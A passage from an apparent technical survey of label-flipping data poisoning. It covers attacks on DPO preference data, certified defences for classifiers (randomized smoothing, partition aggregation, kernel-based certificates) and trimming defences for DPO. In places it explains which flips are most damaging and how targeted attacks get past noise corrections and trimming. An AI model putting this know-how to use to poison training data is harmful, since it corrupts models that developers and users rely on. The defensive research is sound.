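As the theory suggests, the saving falls steadily as the number of pairs per feature increases. This is encouraging because the trend held even though DPO trained the whole model here, while the method computed its flips as if the initial features were fixed.

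The method requires the flips to produce the same reward model as the original attack, so it doesn't find the fewest flips that would make answers longer. An attacker who only wants longer answers might accept a different reward model that needs fewer flips.

### Flipping pairs compared with adding them

Nika and colleagues ask the corresponding question for attackers who add preference pairs and can choose their features freely. A test in one direction explains their lower bound and shows how it compares with flipping. Let Δ = θ† − θ_ref be the step from the reference to the target. If an added pair's label agrees with the target by a margin t, its gradient at θ† pulls toward the target with a strength, measured as an inner product with Δ, of

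$$\frac{t}{1+e^t} \ \le\ 0.28.$$

A pair with a small margin contributes little in this direction, and a pair with a large margin has a small gradient because the target model already fits it. The attacker must therefore add at least $\langle g^\dagger, \Delta\rangle/0.28$ pairs to reach θ† exactly.

The published lower bound is weaker. For an exact target and n existing pairs, it is essentially

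$$\frac{\lambda\|\Delta\|^2}{0.28} - n.$$

This bound follows from the previous one if we assume that every existing pair already helps the attacker as much as the best possible added pair. With λ = 1 and a target 40 units from the reference, the first term is about 5,700, so the bound gives no information for datasets larger than that. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also affects their conclusion that DPO becomes harder to poison than classical RLHF as the target moves away from the reference, because that comparison uses the same lower bound.

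Yang and colleagues summarize this work as showing that the number of pairs an attacker needs to add grows linearly with the dataset. But the linear growth is in the upper bound, which shows only that this many pairs are enough. Linear growth can be necessary if the existing labels contradict the target, because each new honest pair then adds to $\langle g^\dagger, \Delta\rangle$.

One flip can move the gradient as far as several added pairs. In the ten-pair example with θ† = −1, $\langle g^\dagger, \Delta\rangle$ is 8.31, so an attacker who adds data needs at least 30 pairs. Eight flips bring the gradient to within 0.31 of zero, because each one shifts it by 1. In general, a flip shifts the gradient by the margin by which the target contradicts the label, so it has more effect than any added pair once that margin exceeds 0.28. However, the attacker can only flip pairs that are in the dataset,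 while Nika and colleagues let their attacker create a pair for any direction.

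## How many flipped labels can a classifier's prediction survive?

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training labels, existing certificates prove that a typical prediction survives up to a few hundred flips, and that some survive 1,000. Each certificate covers a single prediction, regardless of how the flips change the model's parameters, unlike the certificates for a target policy.

A test point has a certified radius of r if its prediction provably stays the same after any r or fewer label flips. An exact certificate gives the largest such r. A conservative certificate may give a smaller number, such as 3 when the largest is 10, but never a larger one.

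Certified accuracy at r flips is the share of test points that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least r. If a classifier gets four of five test points right, with radii of 0, 2, 5 and 8, its certified accuracy is 80% at zero flips and 40% at three. A large radius is of little use unless the predictions are also accurate. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an unlimited radius, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time.

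Like the tests for a target policy, a radius is useful when the data are already corrupted. If at most K labels are wrong, a prediction with a radius of at least K is the one the clean labels would have produced.

### Adding random label noise

Adding random label flips can make a prediction less sensitive to flips chosen by an attacker. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) consider flipping each label with probability q, training a classifier on the result and recording its prediction. The smoothed classifier returns the most likely prediction over the random draws.

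The noise partly masks the attacker's flips. With two classes and q = 0.3, a label that starts as 1 is still 1 in 70% of the draws, or in 30% if the attacker flips it to 0 before the noise is added. Each label the attacker flips adds $(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$ to the KL divergence between the two distributions of noisy labels.

Let p be the probability of the most likely prediction. To change the smoothed prediction, the attacker must lower p to one half. The KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p is $-\tfrac12\log(4p(1-p))$. Training cannot make two distributions of labels easier to tell apart, so r flips cannot change the prediction if

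$$r\,(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q} \ <\ -\tfrac12\log\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this certifies four flips. With q = 0.45 and the same p, it would certify 80, but so much noise makes a probability of 0.99 harder to reach. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same p but requires more computation in advance.

To certify 500 flips at q = 0.3, the formula requires 1 − p to be around $10^{-148}$. No feasible number of retraining runs could confirm such a small probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid retraining by using a least-squares classifier on fixed features. Its score for a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels,

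$$\sum_i \alpha_i y_i,$$

where each $y_i$ is 0 or 1 and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the features. The classifier predicts 1 if the score is at least ½. The random flips are independent, so the Chernoff inequality gives

$$P\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde y_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \ \le\ \min_{s>0}\ e^{s/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-s\alpha_i\tilde y_i}\big],$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the noisy label. Each expectation has only two terms, and finding the best s is an easy problem in one variable. An upper bound on the probability of the opposite prediction gives a lower bound on p, which goes into the formula for r. The method never actually draws any random labels, so the certificate is certain and not just highly probable.

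The table shows results for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training labels. The undefended row gives a neural network's accuracy under real attacks, so its worst-case accuracy could be lower. The other rows give certified accuracy.

| | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
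| Smoothed, q = 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Smoothed, q = 0.45 | 78.6% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 59.5% |

The defense reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues report 94.5% for their classifier, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. At 2,000 flips, the certified accuracy for q = 0.3 is below the 50% that a constant classifier would achieve.

Predictions on harder tasks are certified against fewer flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flips. On 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, certified accuracy was only 54% at 100 flips with the best noise setting. The features for the reviews were averages of word vectors, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect better features to help considerably.

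### One vote per part

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set instead of adding noise. They sort the examples without using the labels, assign them in turn to separate parts, and train one classifier on the labels in each part. The final prediction is the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to only one part, so one flip can change at most one vote.

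Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and for some test image 620 classifiers vote for cat, 250 for dog and 130 for other classes. Changing a cat vote to a dog vote reduces the gap of 370 by two. After 185 changes, cat and dog have 435 votes each, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. The radius is 185 if the rule favours cat and 184 if it favours dog. In general, the radius is half the gap between the top two classes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. With 1,000 parts, the radius can never exceed 500, even if the vote is unanimous.

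The classifiers can share features learned without labels from all the images, since label flips don't affect those features. The table gives the results. The median radius is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 25 |
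| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 500 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1,500 |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the limit on the radius but leaves each classifier with fewer labels. Accuracy drops only slightly, because many mediocre classifiers can still produce a good majority vote. Much of this result depends on the classifiers sharing features, which they can't do in the same way if attackers can add or remove whole images. Against such attackers, the best median radius on CIFAR-10 was nine.

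Levine and Feizi also tested an extreme case in which each part contains a single label. To tell 1s from 7s, they first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each label then counted only as a vote on which cluster contains the 1s. Certified accuracy was 95.5% even at 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels. This works because clustering separates the images into the right groups, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

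*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version of the method, *Finite Aggregation*, which improves the certificates by using each example in several classifiers. There may be limited room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, N/n is 1,000 if 50 labels are enough. The paper proves the conjecture in several cases. If it holds generally, partition aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that its classifiers learn from as few examples as possible.

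A constant factor can still matter in practice, and the certificate is loose partly because it assumes that one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote. This is plausible for a classifier trained on 50 labels but far too pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. With ten parts, the assumption limits the certified radius to five, however stable the classifiers are. Improving the certificate requires calculating how many flips each classifier can withstand.

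### Exact certificates for wide networks

That calculation is difficult because every choice of flips leads to a different trained model. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) presents LabelCert, a method that solves it for very wide neural networks. LabelCert uses the neural tangent kernel, which assigns each pair of inputs a number Q(x, x′) that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses this kernel.

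With labels of +1 and −1, the SVM's prediction for a test point t is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q(x_i,t).$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$, each between 0 and a cap chosen by the developer. A lower cap means stronger regularization. The attacker's problem is nested because the attacker chooses the labels y, and training then sets α using those labels.

LabelCert turns this into a single problem. SVM training is convex, so its optimality conditions fully describe its solution. The method adds these conditions as constraints, and a solver chooses the flips and the weights together. Some constraints multiply a label by a weight, but a label has only two possible values, so extra variables can make these constraints linear. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the lowest score the program can reach for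 the original prediction is positive, no attack within the budget changes that prediction; otherwise, at least one does.

This reformulation is exact, but solving the program is NP-hard. The program has three binary variables per label, which limits the method to a few hundred labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it to neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, a task where labels are often scarce.

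These experiments also showed how much pointwise certificates can understate robustness. A pointwise certificate lets the attacker choose different flips for every test point, although a real attacker can corrupt the training set only once. Suppose there are three test points, and changing each prediction takes a different flip. No point has a certified radius of 1, but an attacker with one flip can change only one of the three predictions.

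A collective certificate gives the number of predictions guaranteed to survive any single attack. On a two-class citation graph with 20 labels and a budget of four flips, pointwise certificates covered no predictions, while collective certificates covered more than 40% for each network type compared. The certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 and MNIST are pointwise, so more predictions may survive any single attack than those figures suggest.

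### When the best attack is to flip the largest contributions

ScaLabelCert avoids the hard optimization problem by using strong regularization. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the cap on the SVM's weights is low enough, training sets every weight to the cap, whatever the labels are.

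The proof looks at the slope of the function that training minimizes. With respect to $\alpha_i$, the slope is at most

$$\text{cap}\times\sum_j |Q(x_i,x_j)| \;-\; 1.$$

If the cap is at most 1 divided by the largest of these sums, the slope is never positive, so raising a weight never makes the objective worse. All the weights therefore end up at the cap. Since they are equal, the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i y_i\,Q(x_i,t)$.

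Each label now makes a fixed contribution to the score, and a flip reverses that contribution. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 in favour of the current prediction, for a total of 11. Flipping the label that contributes 4 lowers the total by 8, to 3. Also flipping the label that contributes 3 lowers it by another 6, to −3, which changes the prediction. No single flip can do this, so the attacker needs two flips and the certified radius is 1.

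Flipping the k labels with the largest contributions is always the best attack, since no other k flips lower the score more. The greedy search for a target gradient could fail because it had to match a vector with overlapping atoms, whereas here the attacker only has to push a single number below zero. Sorting the contributions gives an exact result in a fraction of the time the mixed-integer program needs.

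With more than two classes, the model has a score for each class. To make a rival overtake the predicted class, the attacker again starts with the flips that close the gap between their scores the most. Changing a label from the predicted class to the rival counts twice, because it lowers one score and raises the other. The radius is one less than the smallest number of flips needed for any rival to overtake the predicted class. Checking each rival separately is enough, because if a third class takes the lead first, the prediction has already changed.

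Kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained with a squared loss, doesn't need an especially low cap, because its scores are weighted sums of the labels at any level of regularization. However, finding the weights requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of training examples, which means 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10.

The least-squares classifier in the smoothing method also computes its score as a weighted sum of the labels, so sorting the flips by their effect on the score gives the exact radius of the classifier without added noise. When Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own smoothed classifier, they flipped the labels in this order. On the task with 1s and 7s, accuracy under this attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, so the certificate was fairly tight.

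On CIFAR-10, the SVM version of ScaLabelCert gave nontrivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, without dividing the data. Partition aggregation with 1,000 parts cannot certify any prediction beyond 500 flips. But the backdoor attack that Dey and Islam studied changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, which is more than either method covers.

### Combining radii across parts

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use these calculations to improve partition aggregation, in a method called EnsembleCert. For every classifier and class, EnsembleCert takes the number of flips needed to change that classifier's vote to that class. It then finds the smallest total number of flips that would change the overall result.

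Suppose there are five parts and two classes, with four votes for cat and one for dog. Turning the four cat votes to dog takes 10, 12, 20 and 30 flips respectively. The attacker must turn two of them to change the prediction, which takes at least 22 flips, so the radius is 21. If we assumed that one flip could turn any vote, the radius would be 1.

Additional classes give the attacker more options. If the predicted class is cat and the rival is dog, changing a cat vote to dog closes the gap by two. Changing a cat vote to frog closes it by only one but may take fewer flips. Changing a frog vote to dog also closes it by one. The attacker can make at most one change per classifier and wants to close the gap with the fewest total flips. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which a standard algorithm solves for each rival class in time proportional to the square of the number of parts.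 On CIFAR-10, certification took an average of about 5 seconds per image with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500.

The table gives median radii for EnsembleCert with strongly regularized kernel regression, alongside the earlier results for partition aggregation.

| Dataset | EnsembleCert, few parts | EnsembleCert, many parts | Levine and Feizi, many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) | 392 (1,000 parts) |
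| MNIST | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) | 485 (1,200 parts) |

In the new experiments, dividing the data into a few parts gave larger radii than dividing it into many, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees don't require such fine division. The older medians are higher still, but they come from different classifiers, so this isn't a direct comparison of the certificates. The definitions also favour the new results, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only, while Levine and Feizi count all of them. The new results show that fine division can be wasteful for a particular kind of classifier, but they don't show that ten parts beat the best system with 1,000.

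The advantage of using few parts also depends on regularization. With very weak regularization on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, because a few flips could change even a classifier trained on a large part. With SVMs on CIFAR-10, the median hardly depended on the number of parts, up to the point where one flip was enough to change a vote. Sometimes it was best not to divide the data at all. For 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression still had a certified accuracy close to 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

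Strong regularization can reduce ordinary accuracy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe their SVMs' accuracy as competitive but acknowledge that such a low cap may not maximize it.

### Networks of ordinary size

LabelCert and ScaLabelCert are exact for kernel methods and infinitely wide networks. The output of a real network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units differs from the kernel prediction by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with high probability. Ignoring the unknown constant, this difference falls only from 0.22 at 1,000 units to 0.09 at 10,000. A real network whose score is close to zero could therefore change its prediction within the certified radius.

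A developer can avoid this problem by using the kernel classifier itself. This would be simple for the CIFAR-10 results, because the network took fixed image features as input and had one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation. Its kernel is essentially the inner product of the features. The certified model is in effect a linear classifier, and the guarantee doesn't extend to a deep network that learns its features from the labels.

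Parameter bounding works for finite networks and ordinary training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that computes, for each parameter, an interval containing every value an attacker could produce. Each interval starts as a single point. At every training step, the method bounds the gradient over all parameter values in the intervals and all allowed changes to the current batch of examples, then widens the intervals to include every possible update. After training, the method certifies a prediction if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

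The intervals are valid but loose. Suppose the attacker can flip only one label, and one flip would raise the first parameter by 1 while a different flip would raise the second by 1. The intervals still allow both parameters to rise. The method makes this error at every step because it chooses the worst examples separately for each parameter. It also allows the attacker's full budget in every batch, and wider intervals loosen the bounds on the next gradient.

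Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that with several classes, the intervals can become too wide to certify anything after a few training steps. They compared the method with ScaLabelCert on CIFAR-10, using a single linear layer trained for two passes through the data. ScaLabelCert had higher certified accuracy at every setting they tried, although the two models were similar rather than identical. When they used these loose bounds in EnsembleCert with a small number of parts, the bounds still improved on the assumption that one flip changes a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tightens the intervals with mixed-integer programming and uses the same approach for guarantees about privacy and about removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model.

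### A certificate for preference predictions

Work on preference data is much newer. Yang and colleagues believe their October 2026 paper is the first to design DPO methods that resist these attackers. But the sorting argument also applies to a simple reward model, because predicting which of two answers people prefer is two-class classification.

Suppose a developer fits a linear reward model by least squares with a quadratic penalty, using the preference labels $o_i = \pm1$. For a new pair of answers with feature difference $\Delta\psi_t$, the predicted difference in reward is

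$$\sum_i o_i\,c_i, \qquad c_i = \Delta\psi_t^\top\Big(\sum_j\Delta\psi_j\Delta\psi_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\Delta\psi_i.$$

The coefficients $c_i$ don't depend on the labels, so the best attack is again to flip the largest contributions first, and sorting the contributions gives the exact radius. For example, if the data consist only of ten votes on the same two answers, eight for A and two for B, every vote counts equally. Three flips produce a tie, and a fourth reverses the prediction.

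Standard reward models and DPO use the logistic loss instead. The weight of each label then depends on how well the model fits it, so sorting is no longer exact. With strong regularization, all margins stay close to zero and the weights are nearly constant, so sorting is a good approximation but gives no guarantee. For log-linear DPO, the earlier bound on how far K flips can change the log-odds between two answers gives a conservative guarantee.

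A prediction can have a small radius even when the dataset is large. Suppose a reward model has 160,000 training pairs, but 20 nearly identical comparisons contribute almost all of a new pair's score, equally and in the same direction. Flipping 11 of those 20 labels reverses the prediction. Wu and colleagues attribute the success of their smallest attack to near-duplicates like these.

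## What can training guarantee when the flips cannot be identified?

Training can guarantee a limit on how far any K flips can move the model, even if nobody knows which labels the attacker flipped. In their October 2026 defence paper, Yang and colleagues prove such limits for two versions of DPO, called Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K. But a tighter limit on the gradient already holds for ordinary DPO. The evidence for the new methods is therefore mainly experimental, and the results depended heavily on the attack.

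### Removing the pairs with the highest impact

Trim-K removes the K pairs whose labels could do the most damage and trains ordinary DPO on the rest. It measures possible damage by the length of a pair's atom, β‖Δψ_i‖, which Yang and colleagues call the pair's impact. Flips don't change this length, so the defender can rank the pairs correctly from corrupted data.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the high-impact ones less weight. If a pair has rank r, counting from the highest impact, its weight is

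$$e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau} \quad\text{for } r \le K,$$

and 1 for all other pairs. A very small τ gives nearly the same result as Trim-K, and a very large τ gives nearly ordinary DPO. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The weights of the top 48,000 pairs then ran from 0.09 to almost 1, and together those pairs counted as much as about 18,000 ordinary ones.

### Clean bias and surviving attack

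The guarantee compares Trim-K on corrupted labels with ordinary DPO on clean ones. Sort the n pairs so that their impacts satisfy $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_n$. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of pair i with its clean label, G the set of pairs that Trim-K keeps, and A the set of pairs that the attacker flipped. The two average gradients differ by

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n-K}\sum_{i \in G} g_i - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i}_{\text{clean bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n-K}\sum_{i \in A \cap G} v_i}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

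The clean bias comes from deleting data, so it is present even if there was no attack. The surviving attack comes from flips among the pairs that Trim-K kept. There are at most K such flips, each with an impact of at most $s_{K+1}$, so the surviving attack has length at most $Ks_{K+1}/(n-K)$.

To bound the clean bias, note that a pair's gradient is its reversed atom times a probability, so it is never longer than $s_i$. Dropping the top K pairs changes the average by at most $(s_1+\dots+s_K)/n$. Giving the remaining pairs more weight to make up for this adds at most $Ks_{K+1}/n$. The total is

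$$\Delta = \frac{s_1+\dots+s_K}{n} + \frac{Ks_{K+1}}{n} + \frac{Ks_{K+1}}{n-K}.$$

The bound on the parameters follows from comparing two training runs that start at the same point, one on clean labels and one on corrupted labels with Trim-K. If both take gradient steps of size η and the trimmed loss is strongly convex with constant m, each step multiplies the gap between their parameters by at most 1 − ηm and adds at most ηΔ. The gap therefore never exceeds Δ/m. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the squared gap, and so at most $\tfrac12(\Delta/m)^2$.

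This proof requires a log-linear policy and a K at least as large as the true number of flips, K*. As in the earlier analysis of standard DPO, training must also keep the parameters within some distance R of the reference parameters, and the remaining pairs must cover every direction in which the parameters move.

Yang and colleagues also add a quadratic penalty with strength λ, as in the May paper. The penalty raises the curvature from m to m + λ but pulls the model toward the reference, so the bound on the gap becomes (Δ + λR)/(m + λ).

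### Why the bound never favours the defence

With no defence, K flips change the average gradient by $\frac1n\sum_{i \in A}v_i$, which has length at most $(s_1+\dots+s_K)/n$, the first term of Δ. The other two terms are positive unless every remaining pair has zero impact, so we can never use Δ to prove that Trim-K is better than no defence. The corresponding formula for Soft-Trim-K also always exceeds the bound for ordinary DPO.

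The table shows the limits on the gradient error if every pair has an impact of 1. For Soft-Trim-K, τ is 5K/12, the same ratio as in the experiments.

| | K/n = 1% | K/n = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.010 | 0.300 |
| Trim-K | 0.030 | 1.029 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.033 | 1.195 |

Part of this gap reflects a real weakness. An attacker who knows the defence can flip K of the remaining pairs instead, and each flip then has a larger effect because the dataset is smaller. In the earlier example of ten pairs whose atoms all equal 1, two flips shift the average gradient by 0.2. If the defender first removes two pairs, two flips among the other eight shift it by 0.25.

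The rest of the gap comes from overestimating the clean bias. Suppose instead that two of the ten atoms equal 2 and the other eight equal 0.2. Without a defence, two flips can shift the average gradient by 0.4. With Trim-K, the surviving attack is at most 0.05. At the reference policy, where every label has a probability of one half, the clean bias is 0.18. The total of 0.23 is below 0.4, so Trim-K helps there even though Δ is 0.49. Trim-K can improve on ordinary DPO only when the clean bias is smaller than its bound, as it is here.

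Trim-K can have the smaller bound on the parameters in slightly more cases, because this bound also divides by the curvature. Removing K pairs can raise the average curvature by a factor of at most n/(n − K), since the remaining pairs contribute the same total curvature as before. Trim-K's bound can therefore be smaller only if $s_{K+1}$ is less than K/(2n − K) times the average impact of the removed pairs. This threshold is 0.5% of the average for K/n = 1% and 18% for K/n = 30%. In the main experiment, the targeted attacker's flips among the remaining pairs had on average about half the impact of those among the removed pairs, which suggests that the ratio of $s_{K+1}$ to the average impact of the removed pairs was well above 18%.

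These bounds are also far too large to be informative. With 384 features, impacts of 1 and λ = 0.001, the curvature m + λ is at most about 0.00165. The bound on the KL divergence for Trim-K is then at least 166 for K/n = 1% and 194,000 for K/n = 30%. All the divergences Yang and colleagues measured were below 1.1.

### Results with 30% of labels flipped

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. After training, Yang and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the clean policy over 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 new prompts. A value of zero means the defence fully restored the clean policy, but KL divergence does not measure how good the responses are.

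They tested flipping 48,000 random pairs, flipping the 48,000 pairs with the highest impact, and a targeted attack that used binary matching pursuit to aim for the mirror image of the clean solution. They also compared four existing methods. Noise-corrected DPO, from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), adjusts the loss for a known rate of random flips. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly. WDPO and KLDPO guard against differences between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

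| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
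| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K did best against the highest-impact flips, where it cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the ideal case for the method, because it removed exactly the pairs the attacker had flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on less data. None of the three attacks was designed to get around the defence, for example by flipping the next 48,000 pairs in the ranking.

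Against the targeted attack, trimming alone was worse than no defence. Trim-K removed only 42% of the flips, so it deleted 27,768 correctly labelled pairs and left 27,768 flips in the data. Adding the quadratic penalty to ordinary DPO reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296. Combining the penalty with Trim-K lowered it further to 0.1176, and combining it with Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.1232. Ranking by impact contributed to this, because removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs with nonzero impact gave a divergence about 0.009 higher than Trim-K did.

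WDPO had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack, 0.103. In this experiment, WDPO also penalized distance from the reference, and at the start of training its penalty was ten times as strong as the one with λ = 0.001. Part of its advantage may therefore come from stronger regularization, which Trim-K could also use. The drawback is that WDPO's divergence was 0.096 even without an attack.

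The zeros in the no-attack column apply to a defender who knows there was no attack and sets K to zero. When Yang and colleagues trained on clean data with K still at 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Both are small compared with the divergence of 0.069 with the penalty.

### Smaller attacks and nonlinear policies

At smaller budgets, the penalty can do more harm than the attack. The evidence comes from the targeted attacks on three smaller datasets described earlier, where Yang and colleagues measured the divergence over only the two responses in each new pair. Those numbers therefore aren't comparable with the ones above.

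| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback-Binarized | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 5%, the penalty at least doubled the divergence on every dataset, and trimming made almost no difference. At 10%, the penalty made little difference on the Stanford data but still increased divergence on the other two. At 20% and 30%, it reduced divergence on all three. Many of the successful attacks described earlier changed 5% of the labels or fewer, so these defences work best at budgets larger than many attackers need. An average over all prompts can miss a narrow attack, such as one that promotes a single response, so a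 small divergence doesn't prove that a small attack is harmless.

The results were similar for the small nonlinear policy described earlier, although the guarantees don't cover it. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K alone. It was 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with Trim-K and the penalty together.

### Why corrections for random flips can backfire

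Noise-corrected DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each label flips independently with a known probability ε. Let ℓ(z) be the DPO loss on a pair whose observed label has margin z. They replace it with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which, on average over the random flips, equals the loss on the clean label.

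A flip changes the DPO loss by exactly the margin, so ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\ell(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

The correction pushes the model further toward every observed label. With ε = 0.3, the extra push is 0.75 times the atom, whether the label is correct or flipped. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so if the flips are random, the extra push is in the right direction on average.

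For log-linear DPO, the remaining error can be written exactly. Adding up the corrected gradients shows that they differ from the clean ones by

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\Big(\sum_{i \in A}v_i - \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\Big).$$

The method implicitly assumes that the flipped atoms add up to a fraction ε of the total, which is nearly true for random flips in a large dataset. But an attacker can choose flips that badly violate this assumption, and the method then multiplies the mismatch by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 for ε = 0.3.

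This explains much of the failure in the experiment. The attacker's target, the mirror image of the clean solution, is where training would end if every label were reversed. To reach it, the flipped atoms must add up to the sum of all the atoms. Atoms that point in different directions partly cancel, so a well-chosen 30% of them came within 9.4% of that sum. The error of ordinary DPO is then roughly the sum of all the atoms, and the error after the correction is (1 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.75 times as large. In the experiment, noise-corrected DPO and Dr. DPO ended between 54 and 58 units from the clean solution, farther than the attacker's target, which is 40.3 units away.

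Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem is still useful when careless annotators cause the flips. For log-linear policies whose training data cover the features well, it bounds the loss in reward by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With 30% random flips, a developer needs about 6.25 times as much data to get the same bound as with clean labels. In a test with film reviews and 40% random flips, noise-corrected DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. But more data would not remove the mismatch that an attacker creates by choosing the flips.

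Dr. DPO fails for a related reason. It treats high loss as a sign of noise, but once the model has learned from the flipped labels, the correct labels that contradict them also have high loss. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) uses a loss that shrinks the influence of badly fitting pairs toward zero, so it also needs a model that mostly agrees with the correct labels.

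*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes methods that assume a noise model from distributionally robust methods, which prepare for the worst dataset within some distance of the observed one. KLDPO measures this distance by KL divergence, so it can reweight the observed pairs but not add new ones. If the attacker flipped the only label on a pair, reweighting can't restore the clean label, so the guarantee doesn't cover the clean dataset. *TPO* (2026) tests another distributionally robust method with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped, either at random or according to their margins. But it chooses the method's settings using clean validation data, which the defender here doesn't have.

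### Removing the labels that fit worst

A defence can also remove pairs according to how badly their labels fit. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study an attacker who inspects the data and then changes up to a fraction ε of the pairs in any way, including their features. Their guarantees cover flips chosen by an attacker, although Yang and colleagues list the work among methods for random noise. The method trains a separate reward model instead of using DPO.

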